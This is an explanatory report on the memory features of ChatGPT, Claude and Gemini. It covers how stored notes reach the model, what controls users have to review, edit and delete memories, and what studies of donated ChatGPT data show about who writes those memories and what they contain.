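# User review of stored memories in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

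## How an assistant's memory works and where the user's review comes in

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are chat assistants. A person types a message, and a large language model (software trained to continue text) writes the reply. All three now have a feature called memory, which carries information about a user from one conversation to the next. For example, the assistant saves a note that someone is vegetarian, is moving house in June or likes short answers, and the model receives that note when the person starts another chat. Users of each product can see what it has stored and correct or delete at least part of it.

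User review means a user reading stored memories and deciding whether to keep, correct or delete them. The protection this gives depends on how often users do it, how closely they read, and whether the memory page and the delete button work as they appear to.

### Why a language model forgets

A language model does not learn from its conversations. Training fixes the numbers inside it, and the company then runs the same file for everybody. In *Training is not the same as chatting*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) describes a model as a stateless function, which takes in text, returns a continuation and keeps no record of either.

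Even within a single conversation, a model appears to remember earlier messages because the program sends them again with each request. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, illustrates this with a knock-knock joke. To get past "Who's there?", the program has to send the opening line, the model's reply and the user's answer together, because each request is "independent and stateless". The chat window does this out of the user's sight. A model can accept only a limited amount of text at once. Engineers measure this limit, called the context window, in tokens, which are pieces of text that average about three quarters of a word.

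A new chat contains none of the old messages, so the model can't use them. Willison had heard from people who had wasted weeks pasting material into ChatGPT to "train" it for later conversations.

Memory software stores notes outside the model and adds them to the start of each new conversation, which changes the text the model reads but not the model itself. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) write this as p = [M ‖ q] in *PersistBench*, a benchmark of how models misuse such notes. M is the set of notes, q is the user's question, the double bar means joining the two, and p is the text the model reads. In the simplest version, which they attribute to many deployed systems, all of M is included every time, so the model reads a note about someone's taste in music even when answering a question about tax.

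### One fact, from remark to changed answer

ChatGPT's original memory, which OpenAI began testing in February 2024, shows the cycle most clearly. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the feature, gives the example of a parent who mentions in passing that her toddler loves jellyfish.

Above that message, the model's input also contains the description of a tool called "bio". In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement, Willison (2024) got ChatGPT to print the description. According to the description, the model should address a message to the tool and write "whatever information you want to remember", and that information will appear in the "model set context" of future conversations. "Deciding to remember" therefore means generating a message to bio, such as "The user has a toddler who loves jellyfish".

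The tool then stores the line and returns a confirmation. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, saw these steps in chat records donated by 80 ChatGPT users. They searched for the confirmation, "model set context updated", and traced back to the model's message containing the line and the user's message just before it.

Some weeks later, the parent opens a new chat and asks for help with a birthday card. Before the model reads her request, the software adds her stored notes to its input. The security researcher Johann Rehberger got ChatGPT to print this part of its input for Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (2025). It was a list of dated one-line statements, such as one that the user likes ice cream and cookies. The model reads the note about jellyfish along with the parent's request and suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

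The file was small at first. OpenAI research scientist Liam Fedus said it would hold a couple of thousand tokens (Fortune, 2024). That is roughly 1,500 words, which a person could read in a few minutes.

Errors get in when the model turns a remark into a note, because it has to choose what matters and put it in its own words. One user in the donated records asked for bands like Nirvana, and the assistant wrote "User likes Nirvana." That is probably true, but people also ask for such lists for someone else. Another user wanted cheap meals that would give more energy through the day, and the assistant recorded a wish to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. Most of the notes were system-initiated memories, meaning the assistant wrote them without being asked to remember anything. Dash and colleagues also suspect that old notes influence new ones, because the wording of new notes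 overlapped more with a user's history when earlier notes were counted as part of it. This is weak evidence, since a longer text offers more chances of a match anyway.

### Saved memory and chat-history memory

The jellyfish line is a saved memory, which is a short note stored as a separate item and supplied to the model in later conversations until somebody deletes it. In April 2025 OpenAI added chat-history memory, which is information the assistant draws from past conversations without storing it as an item the user can list. Rehberger found this information below the saved notes, as numbered statements about his habits and interests, most with a confidence label, followed by his own messages from about 40 recent chats. He could manage the saved notes in the settings, but he could not inspect or change the other material except by getting the model to print it. Willison (2025), in *I really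 don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, came across chat-history memory by accident when he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and got one with a "Half Moon Bay" sign in the background, because earlier chats had mentioned the town. Since June 2026 OpenAI has been moving users to a system that builds memory in the background from many chats at once, which OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes. The user sees a memory summary, a readable overview of what the assistant remembers. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, warns that the summary may omit details, which makes it much harder to check than a list of separate notes.

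### Why the checker has to be the user

Suppose the file contains "prefers blunt feedback". No database holds the right answer, and no program can look it up.

A program can check whether the conversation supports a note. Dash and colleagues did this with a second language model, which graded each note from "directly stated" down to "unsupported or contradicted". In one of their examples, a user asked for a cover letter and uploaded a file, and the assistant noted the user's name. The grading model wrongly marked the note as unsupported because it had not seen the file. The check could also approve a false note. If someone asks for blunt comments on one cover letter, a note can match the request almost word for word and still be false as a description of what that person wants from now on. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) separates what a system has seen about a user from what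 it has concluded about them. Most of the evidence relevant to those conclusions is in the user's head.

*The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a study of models that make up attributes for their users, gives some reason to doubt that a model can check its own notes. Within a single model, self-checks tracked this over-inference moderately well, but across models, those that reported the least over-inference committed the most. A claim can also seem more certain once it is stored. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found that when two agent systems stored proposals that their users had never acknowledged, they recorded most of them as confirmed facts.

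Stored memories also go out of date. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, one person described an assistant still bringing up a cold from weeks earlier, and another complained that however openly they talked, the companion "still thinks I am very guarded". OpenAI acknowledges in *Dreaming* that saved memories tend to go stale and become incorrect. Memories that a user has checked and approved may therefore become wrong later, even if the assistant adds nothing new.

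It would matter less if a wrong note just sat there. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, measured what one line can do. The experiment put 100 everyday questions to five models, on matters such as health, money and safety, each with two or three critical points that a good answer had to include. The only change between runs was in the notes about the user. After the addition of "Prefers short, simple answers", the share of answers missing a critical point rose in every model:

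| Model | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Between 78% and 96% of the answers with a gap showed no sign that anything was missing. This makes it hard for users to notice a bad note by its effects, such as a missing warning, so they would have to find the note itself.

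In the same experiment, the models also wrote their own notes. In a first chat, about tidying a garage or planning a dinner menu, the user said that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. The models recorded this in 78% to 100% of runs, usually as a general trait. In later answers on unrelated subjects, four of the five models missed critical points more often, by 5 to 14 percentage points. Part of that rise came from having had an earlier chat at all. Compared with the same chat without the remark, the rise was clear only for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the evidence is weaker here than for the stated preference. For both results, Cahyono placed the notes in the models' instructions rather than using the companies' own memory products.

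Accurate notes can also make answers worse, and user review is a poor remedy for that. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on questions where the stored notes were irrelevant or should not have changed the answer. The median model brought a note about one part of the user's life into an answer about another in 53% of cases, and deferred to the user's stored beliefs or identity in 97%. The researchers had searched for questions that would cause these failures, so the figures are a poor guide to ordinary use. Still, a user who reads an accurate note has no reason to delete it, and can't tell from the page that it will influence answers it should not affect.

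### Three points at which a person can check a note

The earliest point at which a user can review a memory is before it is stored. *How we built Memory Review* (2025) describes this design at Augment Code, a company that sells a coding assistant. The assistant drafts a memory, a "1 Pending Memory" button appears in the chat, and the user approves, edits or discards the draft. The memory joins the long-term file only after this review. Previously, users who wanted to audit the notes had to open the raw file from time to time. *Semantic Commit* (2025), a research prototype, similarly marks the changes an AI proposes to its store so that a person can verify them. A wrong note does no harm while it awaits review, but each note interrupts the user.

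The user's next chance to review a memory comes just after it is stored. Since September 2024, ChatGPT has shown "Memory updated" when it saves something, with a link to the full list. The conversation is still on the screen, so the user can compare the note with what they said. But the user doesn't have to respond to the notice, and ignoring it in effect accepts the note. This kind of notice also suits a system that writes notes during a chat better than one that synthesizes them in the background from many past chats, because then there is no obvious reply to attach the notice to.

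The user's last chance to review memories is on the settings page, which they can open at any later time. The page shows all the visible memories together, so the user can spot outdated ones. By then, the remark that produced a memory may be months old.

Checking at the notice or on the settings page is after-the-fact review: the memory is already stored and in use.

### What has to happen for a correction to work

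For after-the-fact review to correct an error, four things must all happen.

1. The user opens the page. A file that nobody opens gets no review, however good the controls are.
2. The page shows the entry. Visible memory, the part of stored memory that appears on a page the user can open, may be smaller than what the model can use.
3. The user recognises the entry as wrong. This is easy for a wrong home town and hard for "prefers short, simple answers", which may have been true of one afternoon.
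4. The deletion takes effect. If the same fact survives in an old chat or a connected mailbox, the assistant may repeat it, which is leakage after deletion.

A stored error stays in place if any one of the conditions for correcting it fails. Even a careful user can't fix an entry that the page leaves out, and a working delete button doesn't help if the user reads "User likes Nirvana" and sees no reason to act. Each condition therefore needs its own evidence. For example, a company's detailed documentation of its delete button doesn't show how many people have used it.

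Users can be very frustrated when a correction fails. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) describes an interviewee whose assistant kept revising code to fit a requirement from the start of the work. The interviewee had to abandon the session and start a new one.

### Rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means accepting entries without checking them, so wrong ones pass as easily as right ones. It can look like review when a user opens the page and keeps everything on it.

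The term is familiar from the regulation of automated decisions. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), requires human involvement to be active and more than a token gesture. Its *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a hiring manager who falls short of this. Software rates job applicants red, amber or green, and the manager has been told to review them all, but reads the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as fully automated, even though a person clicked the button. It looks for a reviewer who can change the outcome before it applies and has the authority and competence to do so. Users have authority over their own memories, and usually the competence to review them. But when they review a memory after it has been saved, they are too late to change the outcome before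 it applies, since the memory may already have shaped several answers.

A user who never opens the page hasn't reviewed anything, so this is a failure of the first condition rather than rubber-stamping, and it needs a different remedy. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping either, because a user who keeps all twenty entries may have skimmed them, or the entries may all have been correct. To tell which, a researcher needs to know beforehand which entries are wrong and then check whether users remove those more often than the rest.

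## Company documents: what ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users see and change

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe their memory controls in announcements, release notes and help pages. These documents mainly cover two of the conditions for a successful correction, that the page shows the entry and that deleting it takes effect. They also show how much the products have changed. OpenAI is replacing ChatGPT's original list of separate notes with a summary, while Anthropic has replaced Claude's original summary with a list. Gemini began with notes that users typed or asked it to save, and in November 2026 Google began giving users a summary that also covers what the assistant has picked up without being asked.

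### ChatGPT

On 13 February 2024, OpenAI began testing memory with a small portion of ChatGPT's free and paying users to learn how useful it was. Many of today's controls date from that test. Users could open a list of stored memories in the settings, delete one or all of them, tell ChatGPT in a chat to forget something, or turn memory off. They could also start a temporary chat, which neither used memory nor added to it.

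The general launch followed in April 2024, and on 5 September OpenAI announced that memory was available on the Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise plans. The same update introduced the "Memory updated" notice, which OpenAI said was based on feedback from the test.

OpenAI released chat-history memory first to ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers, in April 2025, and it covered all their past conversations. OpenAI said that people who had already opted out of memory would not get this by default, which implies that everyone else did. Users had no list of what this memory contained, but they could ask ChatGPT what it remembered or turn off its use of chat history. In June 2025, OpenAI began giving free users a lighter version that drew only on recent conversations.

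OpenAI began replacing the list in June 2026, starting with paying users in the United States. An early version of the background process, which the company calls dreaming, had supplemented the saved notes since April 2025 but was never good enough to work alone. OpenAI says it has since cut the computing power needed to serve dreaming to free users to about a fifth, which made it practical to offer them the new system.

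On the summary page, a user can type a correction, highlight a passage and correct it, add new information, or tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when. A user who wants more detail has to ask ChatGPT, which is a weak check because it relies on the model to describe its stored memories fully and accurately.

Dreaming also rewrites memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. With the old list, users largely had to make such updates themselves. However, an entry can now change after the user has checked it. If the trip fell through and the user never mentioned it, an update like this could replace an accurate record of the plan with a false claim that the user went.

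ChatGPT now also lets users check a note just after it has affected an answer. A "Sources" label may appear below the response, and from there the user can open the chat, saved memory, file or email that contributed. Depending on the source, they can correct it, delete it or mark it as not relevant. This may be ChatGPT's most useful prompt to review notes, because it connects a note to an answer the user has just read. However, OpenAI warns that Sources may not show every factor behind a response. A link to a note also doesn't show what the note led ChatGPT to leave out, which was the main harm in Cahyono's experiment.

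Where OpenAI offers the option, ChatGPT users can switch back to the old list of memories. On some plans, they can also search and sort that list and see earlier versions of it. Even when memory is completely off, OpenAI may use context about a user for safety purposes in rare, high-risk situations.

OpenAI has also changed its advice on sensitive information. In 2024 it said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering details such as a user's health unless the user asked it to. On its current help page, OpenAI says that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it and advises them to review their memory settings and Sources, which leaves at least some of the filtering to users.

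### Claude

Anthropic started with a narrower tool, which let Claude search a user's old conversations on request from August 2025. According to BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*, a company spokesperson said that the tool was not persistent memory and that Claude would not build a profile of the user.

Within weeks, Anthropic released a memory feature for Claude. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), it reached the Team plan on 11 September 2025, Enterprise on 18 September and Max on 23 October, with Pro subscribers to follow over the next two weeks. Free users got it on 2 March 2026. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Bringing memory to teams at work*, called memory "fully optional" and told users to enable it in the settings.

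Until 10 July 2026, Claude condensed a user's conversations into a single summary, which it updated every 24 hours. The user could read the summary and tell Claude what to change. Anthropic then replaced the summary with separate entries that Claude writes during a conversation. Since 25 August, the settings have listed these entries under "Topics", where users can open, edit or delete each one.

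Claude's separate memory entries are easier to check than a summary, because the user can correct one without touching the rest. Anthropic says in its current help page, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, that a fix to one topic applies to every conversation from then on. But the change of system also undid some earlier checking, since anyone who had carefully corrected the old summary now had a new set of entries to read. Until 9 September 2026, Anthropic let users export their old memory in case the move had left something out.

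Claude's default has changed too. Users had to turn memory on at first, but a little over a year later, most new users have it on from the start. On the Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans, memory is now on unless the user turns it off. It also starts on for each member of most organisations created on or after 31 October 2026, while members of older organisations have to turn it on themselves.

Claude relies much less on user review for sensitive topics. By default, it does not store information about topics such as a user's health, ethnicity, religion, politics or gender identity. The first time this default prevents something from being saved, Claude shows a notice that lets the user allow such memories. The user makes this choice once, as a standing rule that applies to every conversation, instead of deciding about each note separately.

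If the user allows sensitive topics, a notice appears above the message box each time Claude saves one, so the user can review the item only after it is stored. Older versions of the mobile app can't display this notice, and Anthropic says that Claude does not save sensitive topics there. If the user later turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive items it has stored. Claude never stores some information, even on request, including government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers and immigration status.

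Anthropic does not describe any notice to users when Claude saves an ordinary entry. To see what Claude saved during a chat about a house move, for example, a user has to open the settings or ask Claude.

Anthropic tells users that everything Claude remembers appears under Topics. This is a stronger claim than OpenAI makes for its summary, but it doesn't cover chat-history memory. On paid plans, Claude can still search old conversations, a setting that is on by default. Users can see these searches in the chat, with citations that link to the original conversations.

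Anthropic has also changed some of the rules for Claude's memory. In 2025 it presented separate memory for each project as a guardrail that kept sensitive conversations contained. Claude can now use what it learns in a project in chats outside that project, unless the user turns off "Use account memory" on the project's page. In August 2026 Anthropic still told organisations that turning memory off would immediately delete every member's entries. Now the entries stay, but members can't view or delete them while memory is off, and Claude can use them again if the organisation turns memory back on.

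### Gemini

Google's first version gave users little to check, because Gemini saved facts they stated rather than inferring them. In November 2024, subscribers to the paid Gemini Advanced plan got a page called Saved info, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini chatbot will now remember your interests*. They could type in a fact such as their job or diet, or tell Gemini in a chat, and then view, edit or delete what they had saved. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Remember that I don't own a car" as an example. Such a fact can still go out of date. Free users began to get the page in February 2025, according to Android Authority's *Gemini will now also remember free users' preferences* (2025).

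Google added chat-history memory separately. *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced* (Citron, 2025) announced on 13 February that Gemini could use information from a subscriber's earlier conversations. It listed controls for the conversations themselves, which users could review, delete or keep for a set time.

In August 2025, Google began replacing Saved info with a page called "Personal context", which had a switch for learning from past chats. 9to5Google (2025) reported that the switch was on by default and that the change would reach free and paying users in selected countries. However, Google's Canadian blog post *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* describes the 2025 setting as one for paying subscribers, so the first release may have been narrower. The post also confirms that the setting is on by default in Canada. Free users around the world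 began to get it in February 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026).

Checking what Gemini had learned became harder. In a guide to cleaning up assistants' memories, Android Authority found that an activity log had largely replaced Gemini's clean list. Each entry began with "Prompted", followed by the user's question, which made it hard to find a particular fact. Users often had to delete whole chats that they only suspected of causing a problem.

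Google rolled out Gemini's Memory summary in November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a page that sorts details into categories such as relationships, work and interests. Users can edit or remove these details and view a history of changes. The history is useful for review because someone who checked the page last month could look for what has changed instead of rereading everything.

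The summary can include details that the user never typed into Gemini, because it also draws on connected apps. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, explains that a user can edit the text directly or type a request into a box marked "Add or remove details". She also found that the summary appears in English whatever language the user chatted in. For example, she told Gemini in Afrikaans that she has two cats, and the summary mentioned them in English. Users who don't read English well would find the summary hard to check.

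Oberoi and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember*, found an unfinished "Remembered items" section in the app in late October. It would hold text and images that people explicitly ask Gemini to remember.

Google handles sensitive information differently from Anthropic. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that, with memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from users' chats to personalise answers, and suggests a temporary chat for anything they would rather keep out. Users therefore have to decide before the conversation begins, when they may not know what will come up. For users covered by EU or UK data protection law, Google cites consent as its legal basis for memory, so their default may differ from the Canadian one.

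### The three products in late 2026

This table lists the controls for ordinary personal accounts, except where it refers to organisations. "None described" means no such control appears in the companies' help pages or the press reports above.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default state | On, judging by OpenAI's references to opting out | On; members of older organisations must turn it on | Learning from past chats is on by default in Canada and in the 2025 release; consent is the legal basis in the EU and UK |
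| Notice on writing | "Memory updated" for saved memories, since 2024; none described for dreaming | Only for sensitive topics, once the user has allowed them | None described |
| Item list or summary | Summary; a list for users who keep the older system | List of topics | Summary sorted into categories |
| Editing | Typed or highlighted corrections; saved memories where the control is available | Each topic, or by telling Claude | Direct editing, or a typed request |
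| Deletion | Single saved memories; "Delete and turn off memory" for the whole summary | Single topics, or a reset of everything | Details in the summary; whole chats |
| History of changes | For saved memories, on some plans | None described | Yes |
| Conversations without memory | Temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" | Incognito chat, or memory off for one chat | Temporary chat, which later chats do not draw on |

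None of the three companies describes a general system like Augment Code's, in which users approve memories before they are stored. Users can therefore review ordinary memories that the assistant writes unprompted only after they are already in use. OpenAI's notice is the only documented prompt to review a memory when it is written, and it is part of a system that OpenAI is replacing. Sources can still prompt a ChatGPT user to review a memory later, after it has affected an answer. Otherwise, users have to decide to open a settings page.

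Temporary chats in ChatGPT did not use memory when OpenAI introduced them in 2024. Users now choose before starting a temporary chat whether it can use existing memories, and they can't change this later. A temporary chat adds nothing to memory, but if the user saves it, it becomes an ordinary chat that ChatGPT may draw on from then on.

### What happens when a user deletes a chat

Google tells users who want Gemini to forget a remark to delete the chat that contained it, which stops Gemini from using information from that chat to personalise answers. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat may leave a saved memory behind, because OpenAI stores saved memories separately from chats. OpenAI has warned users about this since it first tested memory.

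Claude's memory used to be a summary, and Anthropic removed deleted conversations from it within 24 hours. Claude now stores memories as separate entries, which are easier to correct, but entries from a deleted conversation remain until the user deletes them too. This changed between the spring and autumn of 2026, although the button for deleting a chat stayed the same.

Users with a work or school account can't delete their Gemini chats, because an administrator controls their activity, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*.

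The companies give different accounts of how long an assistant can go on using a fact after the user deletes it. Anthropic says that changes made through a chat apply to the next conversation. OpenAI says only that deletions and updates can take time to spread through the system. Google says that if a user deletes an email or photo in a connected app, Gemini's answers may not reflect this until days later. During that time, a user could easily conclude that the deletion had failed.

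The companies may also keep copies after a user deletes something. OpenAI's *How chat retention works in ChatGPT* says that deleted chats disappear from the user's view at once and from the company's systems within 30 days, with exceptions for legal reasons and for data it has separated from the user's identity. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, and its *Temporary Chat FAQ* gives the same limit for copies of temporary chats. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, but it keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. It disconnects the reviewed chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. Keeping a copy matters for privacy, but it doesn't by itself mean that the assistant will bring the information up again.

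Google also deletes activity automatically after 18 months unless the user chooses another period. This removes old conversations by age, without anyone reading them, but much of the information in them can go out of date before then.

### Removing one fact from ChatGPT

Suppose a user wants ChatGPT to forget that she is looking for a new job. She mentioned it in passing, asked for interview advice in another chat, uploaded her CV and connected her Gmail account, which contains messages from recruiters. OpenAI's help page implies the following steps.

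1. She removes the job search from the memory summary. OpenAI tells users to delete the item there, but the controls it lists for the summary include no button for deleting a single item. They include typed corrections, "Don't mention this again" and a command that deletes everything in the summary and turns memory off. She would probably have to type a correction.
2. She opens the saved memories, if her account has them, and deletes any note about the job search.
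3. She deletes the chat where she first mentioned it and every other chat where it came up, including archived ones.
4. She deletes the CV from Library, where ChatGPT keeps files.
5. She disconnects Gmail, or removes the recruiters' messages from it. Disconnecting it stops future access, but any chat in which ChatGPT has already used those messages survives, so she has to delete that as well.

She also has to check her custom instructions, the standing directions that users write for ChatGPT, if she mentioned the job search there. OpenAI says memory can use them, but doesn't include them in its list of places to clear. Then she has to wait for the changes to take effect.

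"Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a user's job search less often, but it doesn't delete the chat, file or email that mentions it. Turning memory off doesn't delete her chats either, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if she turns it back on. Telling ChatGPT to forget the job search can remove a saved memory, but typing that request in an ordinary chat creates another conversation that mentions the search.

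For a user who wants ChatGPT to forget a job search, finding the stored details takes longer than deleting them. The memory summary may not mention the job search, because OpenAI leaves out some details that it considers less relevant or unsuitable, or that come from sources it doesn't display individually. The Sources feature can point the user to a particular chat or email, but only after ChatGPT has used it in an answer. The user could delete every mention they remember and still miss a conversation from a year ago.

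OpenAI's instructions differ on how much work it takes to remove something fully. Its article *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they originally shared the information. Doing so would leave our user's CV, her email and the chat about interviews untouched. The advice is incomplete for an account that also draws on files and email, though it made sense when memory consisted mainly of notes and the chats they came from.

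Claude and Gemini users have fewer documented places to check than ChatGPT users, but editing the memory page is not always enough. To remove a topic from Claude, a user deletes it from memory, checks the memory of any project where it came up, and deletes the old chats or turns off chat search. In Gemini, the user edits the summary, deletes the chats and removes the information from any connected app. According to Ellis, a user who wants to clear everything from Gemini has to disable Memory, delete all chats and turn off the "Keep activity" setting.

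### How far to trust a help page

A help page is good evidence that a company has built a control and of how it intends the control to work. For instance, OpenAI's admission that the summary omits details is probably true, since it does nothing to sell the product.

Help pages are less reliable on which controls a particular user has. Google's support page says the Memory summary is available only to adults in the United States with a paid plan. But Keverenge found it working on a free account outside the country, in desktop and mobile browsers, and couldn't find it in the latest version of the mobile app. OpenAI tells readers that if they can't see a setting it describes, their account may not have it yet.

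An omission from these documents is even weaker evidence than a statement in them. Anthropic describes no notice for ordinary memories, so Claude probably shows none, but the help pages may have left it out. The documents also go out of date quickly, as Anthropic's reversals on deleted chats and on organisations show.

A company's description cannot establish that a deletion works. Someone has to test it by deleting a known fact and then trying to get the assistant to repeat it. Ellis did this once, informally, by removing her two cats from the summary. Gemini could no longer give the number of cats she had, but it still referred to her having changed something about cats.

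### No published figures on review

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear to have published no figures on how many users open their memory page, edit an entry or delete one. OpenAI mentions hundreds of millions of users and reports that ChatGPT has become better at recalling facts about them, but does not say how many have looked at their memory summary. It cited test feedback when it introduced the "Memory updated" notice, but did not say how many testers had reviewed their memories or whether more did so afterwards.

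The audit log on Claude's Enterprise plan records when an owner turns memory on or off for the organisation. Anthropic says the log does not record members' edits to their memories, so employers can't use it to check whether members have changed them.

The companies could probably produce figures on how many people review their stored memories. Google lists interaction logs among the data it collects and says it generates metrics to understand how people use Gemini. The lack of published figures is not evidence that such review is either rare or common.

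The most useful figure would be the share of users with stored memories who open the memory page each month, broken down by how they got there. For example, if most visits to ChatGPT's list came from the "Memory updated" notice, replacing the list with a system that has no such notice could sharply reduce review.

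## Donated chat records: who writes the memories and what they say

People with a personal ChatGPT account can request a copy of their data from OpenAI, and more than 1,500 have given theirs to researchers. These donated records are the best evidence from outside OpenAI of what ChatGPT saves about its users.

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to the personal data that a company holds about them. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) used this right to collect chat histories for *Bowling with ChatGPT*. They recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and paid each of them $5 for a full conversation history and a few dollars more for other files. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of use. This method usefully captures chats that people wrote before they knew a researcher would read them. Dash and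 colleagues used 80 of these histories for their study of memory.

A second collection comes from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) recruited 1,252 people through Clickworker, a site for small paid online tasks. Before each upload, a script on the participant's own computer removed names and contact details. Two analyses of memory use these donations. *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, by Garimella, is a quick first pass over 12,112 memories from 766 users. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, by Zaman and Hoque (2026), is an audit of health information.

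All of this evidence concerns ChatGPT's older saved memories. Zaman and Hoque looked for a comparable record for Claude and Gemini and found none.

### Who writes the entries

Dash and colleagues found 2,050 memory entries in 65 of the 80 histories. To see who had initiated each one, they searched the user's preceding message for terms such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save", "add to memory" and "forget". 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message with such a term. The other 96% were system-initiated. The 84 requests came from 25 people, so by this measure 40 of the 65 users with memories had never asked for any of them.

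Garimella's figure is much lower: only 0.6% of the memories in his sample showed any sign that the user had requested them. The gap comes mostly from how each study measured a request, rather than from people on Clickworker asking less often than people on Prolific. Zaman and Hoque studied donations from the same source as Garimella, also found 766 users with memories, and arrived at 4.64%.

| Analysis | People with memories | What the researchers counted | How they detected a request | Share requested |
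|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | 65 | 2,050 entries | Keywords in the preceding message | 4.1% |
| Zaman and Hoque | 766 | 7,051 records | Keywords in four languages, allowing for typos | 4.64% |
| Garimella | 766 | 12,112 unique entries | Labels from a language model | 0.6% |

Garimella had OpenAI's GPT-5 label the memories but doesn't say whether he also gave it the message before each one. If it had only the memory, it would have missed most requests to save something, because "User is vegetarian" reads the same whether or not the user asked for it to be saved.

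The unit of counting also matters, but less. Zaman and Hoque seem to have grouped entries from the same conversation, which would explain why they have 7,051 records and Garimella has 12,112. Their 4.64% is about 327 records. Even if each of those contained only one requested entry, they would make up 2.7% of Garimella's total, more than four times his percentage.

Keyword searches also make mistakes. They would count "Where can I store my bike?" as a request to remember something and miss "From now on, answer in Portuguese." The terms that Dash and colleagues list are all in English, although 30 of their 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. Neither keyword study reports how many of its matches were real requests. A few percent is probably about right, but I would not rely on more precise figures.

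OpenAI's help page told users they were in control of what ChatGPT remembers, but as Dash and colleagues point out, OpenAI also wrote there that ChatGPT may save useful details "without you needing to ask". Zaman and Hoque are therefore too harsh in presenting the result as a conflict with that page. Users can also welcome entries they didn't request. Someone who mentions being vegetarian while asking for a recipe may be glad not to have to repeat it.

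People chose the wording of almost none of the entries in their file, and they may not have seen those entries either. When Zaman and Hoque tried the feature themselves, the "Memory updated" notice did not appear every time ChatGPT saved something. Users may therefore first read an entry on the settings page.

### What the entries contain

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label every entry according to the GDPR's definitions. The model classified 575 entries (28%) as containing personal data, such as a name or details of someone's finances, and 151 (7%) as containing data in categories the law protects more strictly, such as health, sexual orientation or political opinion. Of the 65 users, 59 had at least one entry with personal data, and 35 had at least one in a more strictly protected category.

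These labels are rough. Two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries by hand, and their labels matched each other's 88% of the time but the model's only 74% of the time.

At the time, OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to store sensitive details unless the user asked. Yet even if all 84 requested entries were sensitive, at least 67 of the 151 sensitive entries were stored without a request. Labelling mistakes may account for some of these, but it would take many to account for them all.

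The researchers also looked for psychological content, using seven categories, such as desires, emotions and beliefs, from research on how people understand each other's minds. GPT-4o labelled the entries, then checked its own labels, and found at least one category in 52% of entries. The two researchers agreed with each other 96% of the time and matched the model's labels 93% of the time, so the 52% figure is more reliable than the one for personal data.

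The psychological category is less intimate than it sounds. Nearly three quarters of its entries recorded a desire, which the researchers defined to include ordinary preferences. Emotions appeared in 153 entries, about 7% of the whole set. Still, some entries were very personal, such as a note that a user feared failure, especially in big career decisions, and only the user can say whether a note like that is true.

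Garimella found that about 65% of memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how someone works. One of his examples is a user who wants concise replies, preferably with bullet points. That preference isn't sensitive, but it closely resembles the note that made models leave out critical points in Cahyono's experiment. A user skimming their memories for secrets would overlook it.

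Another 5.8% of the memories (703) identified people other than the user, such as children, former partners and colleagues. More than a quarter of the 766 users had at least one such memory. The true number may be higher, because the upload script had already removed names. A former partner can't check what an entry says about them, so it can be checked only from the user's point of view.

Almost anybody would delete a few of the entries. For example, ChatGPT had saved one student's database username and password, which the student had typed to get help with homework. Garimella's analysis took a few hours and cost less than $10. He spot-checked some of the 23 memories labelled as medical records, and each one he checked contained specific clinical information the user had disclosed. But he reports no systematic check of the labels and warns that the results may not be fully correct, so his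 percentages are best read as approximate.

Estimates of how much of a typical file concerns health depend heavily on who does the labelling. Dash and colleagues' figures imply that 4% to 5% of entries concern health. Zaman and Hoque, using the open model Llama 3.3, report health disclosures in 41% of their records, but most of those disclosures were a user's age, gender or occupation. The same model gave 82% of the records its lowest risk score, which is supposed to mean that they contain no personal health data, so the 41% and 82% figures can't both be right.

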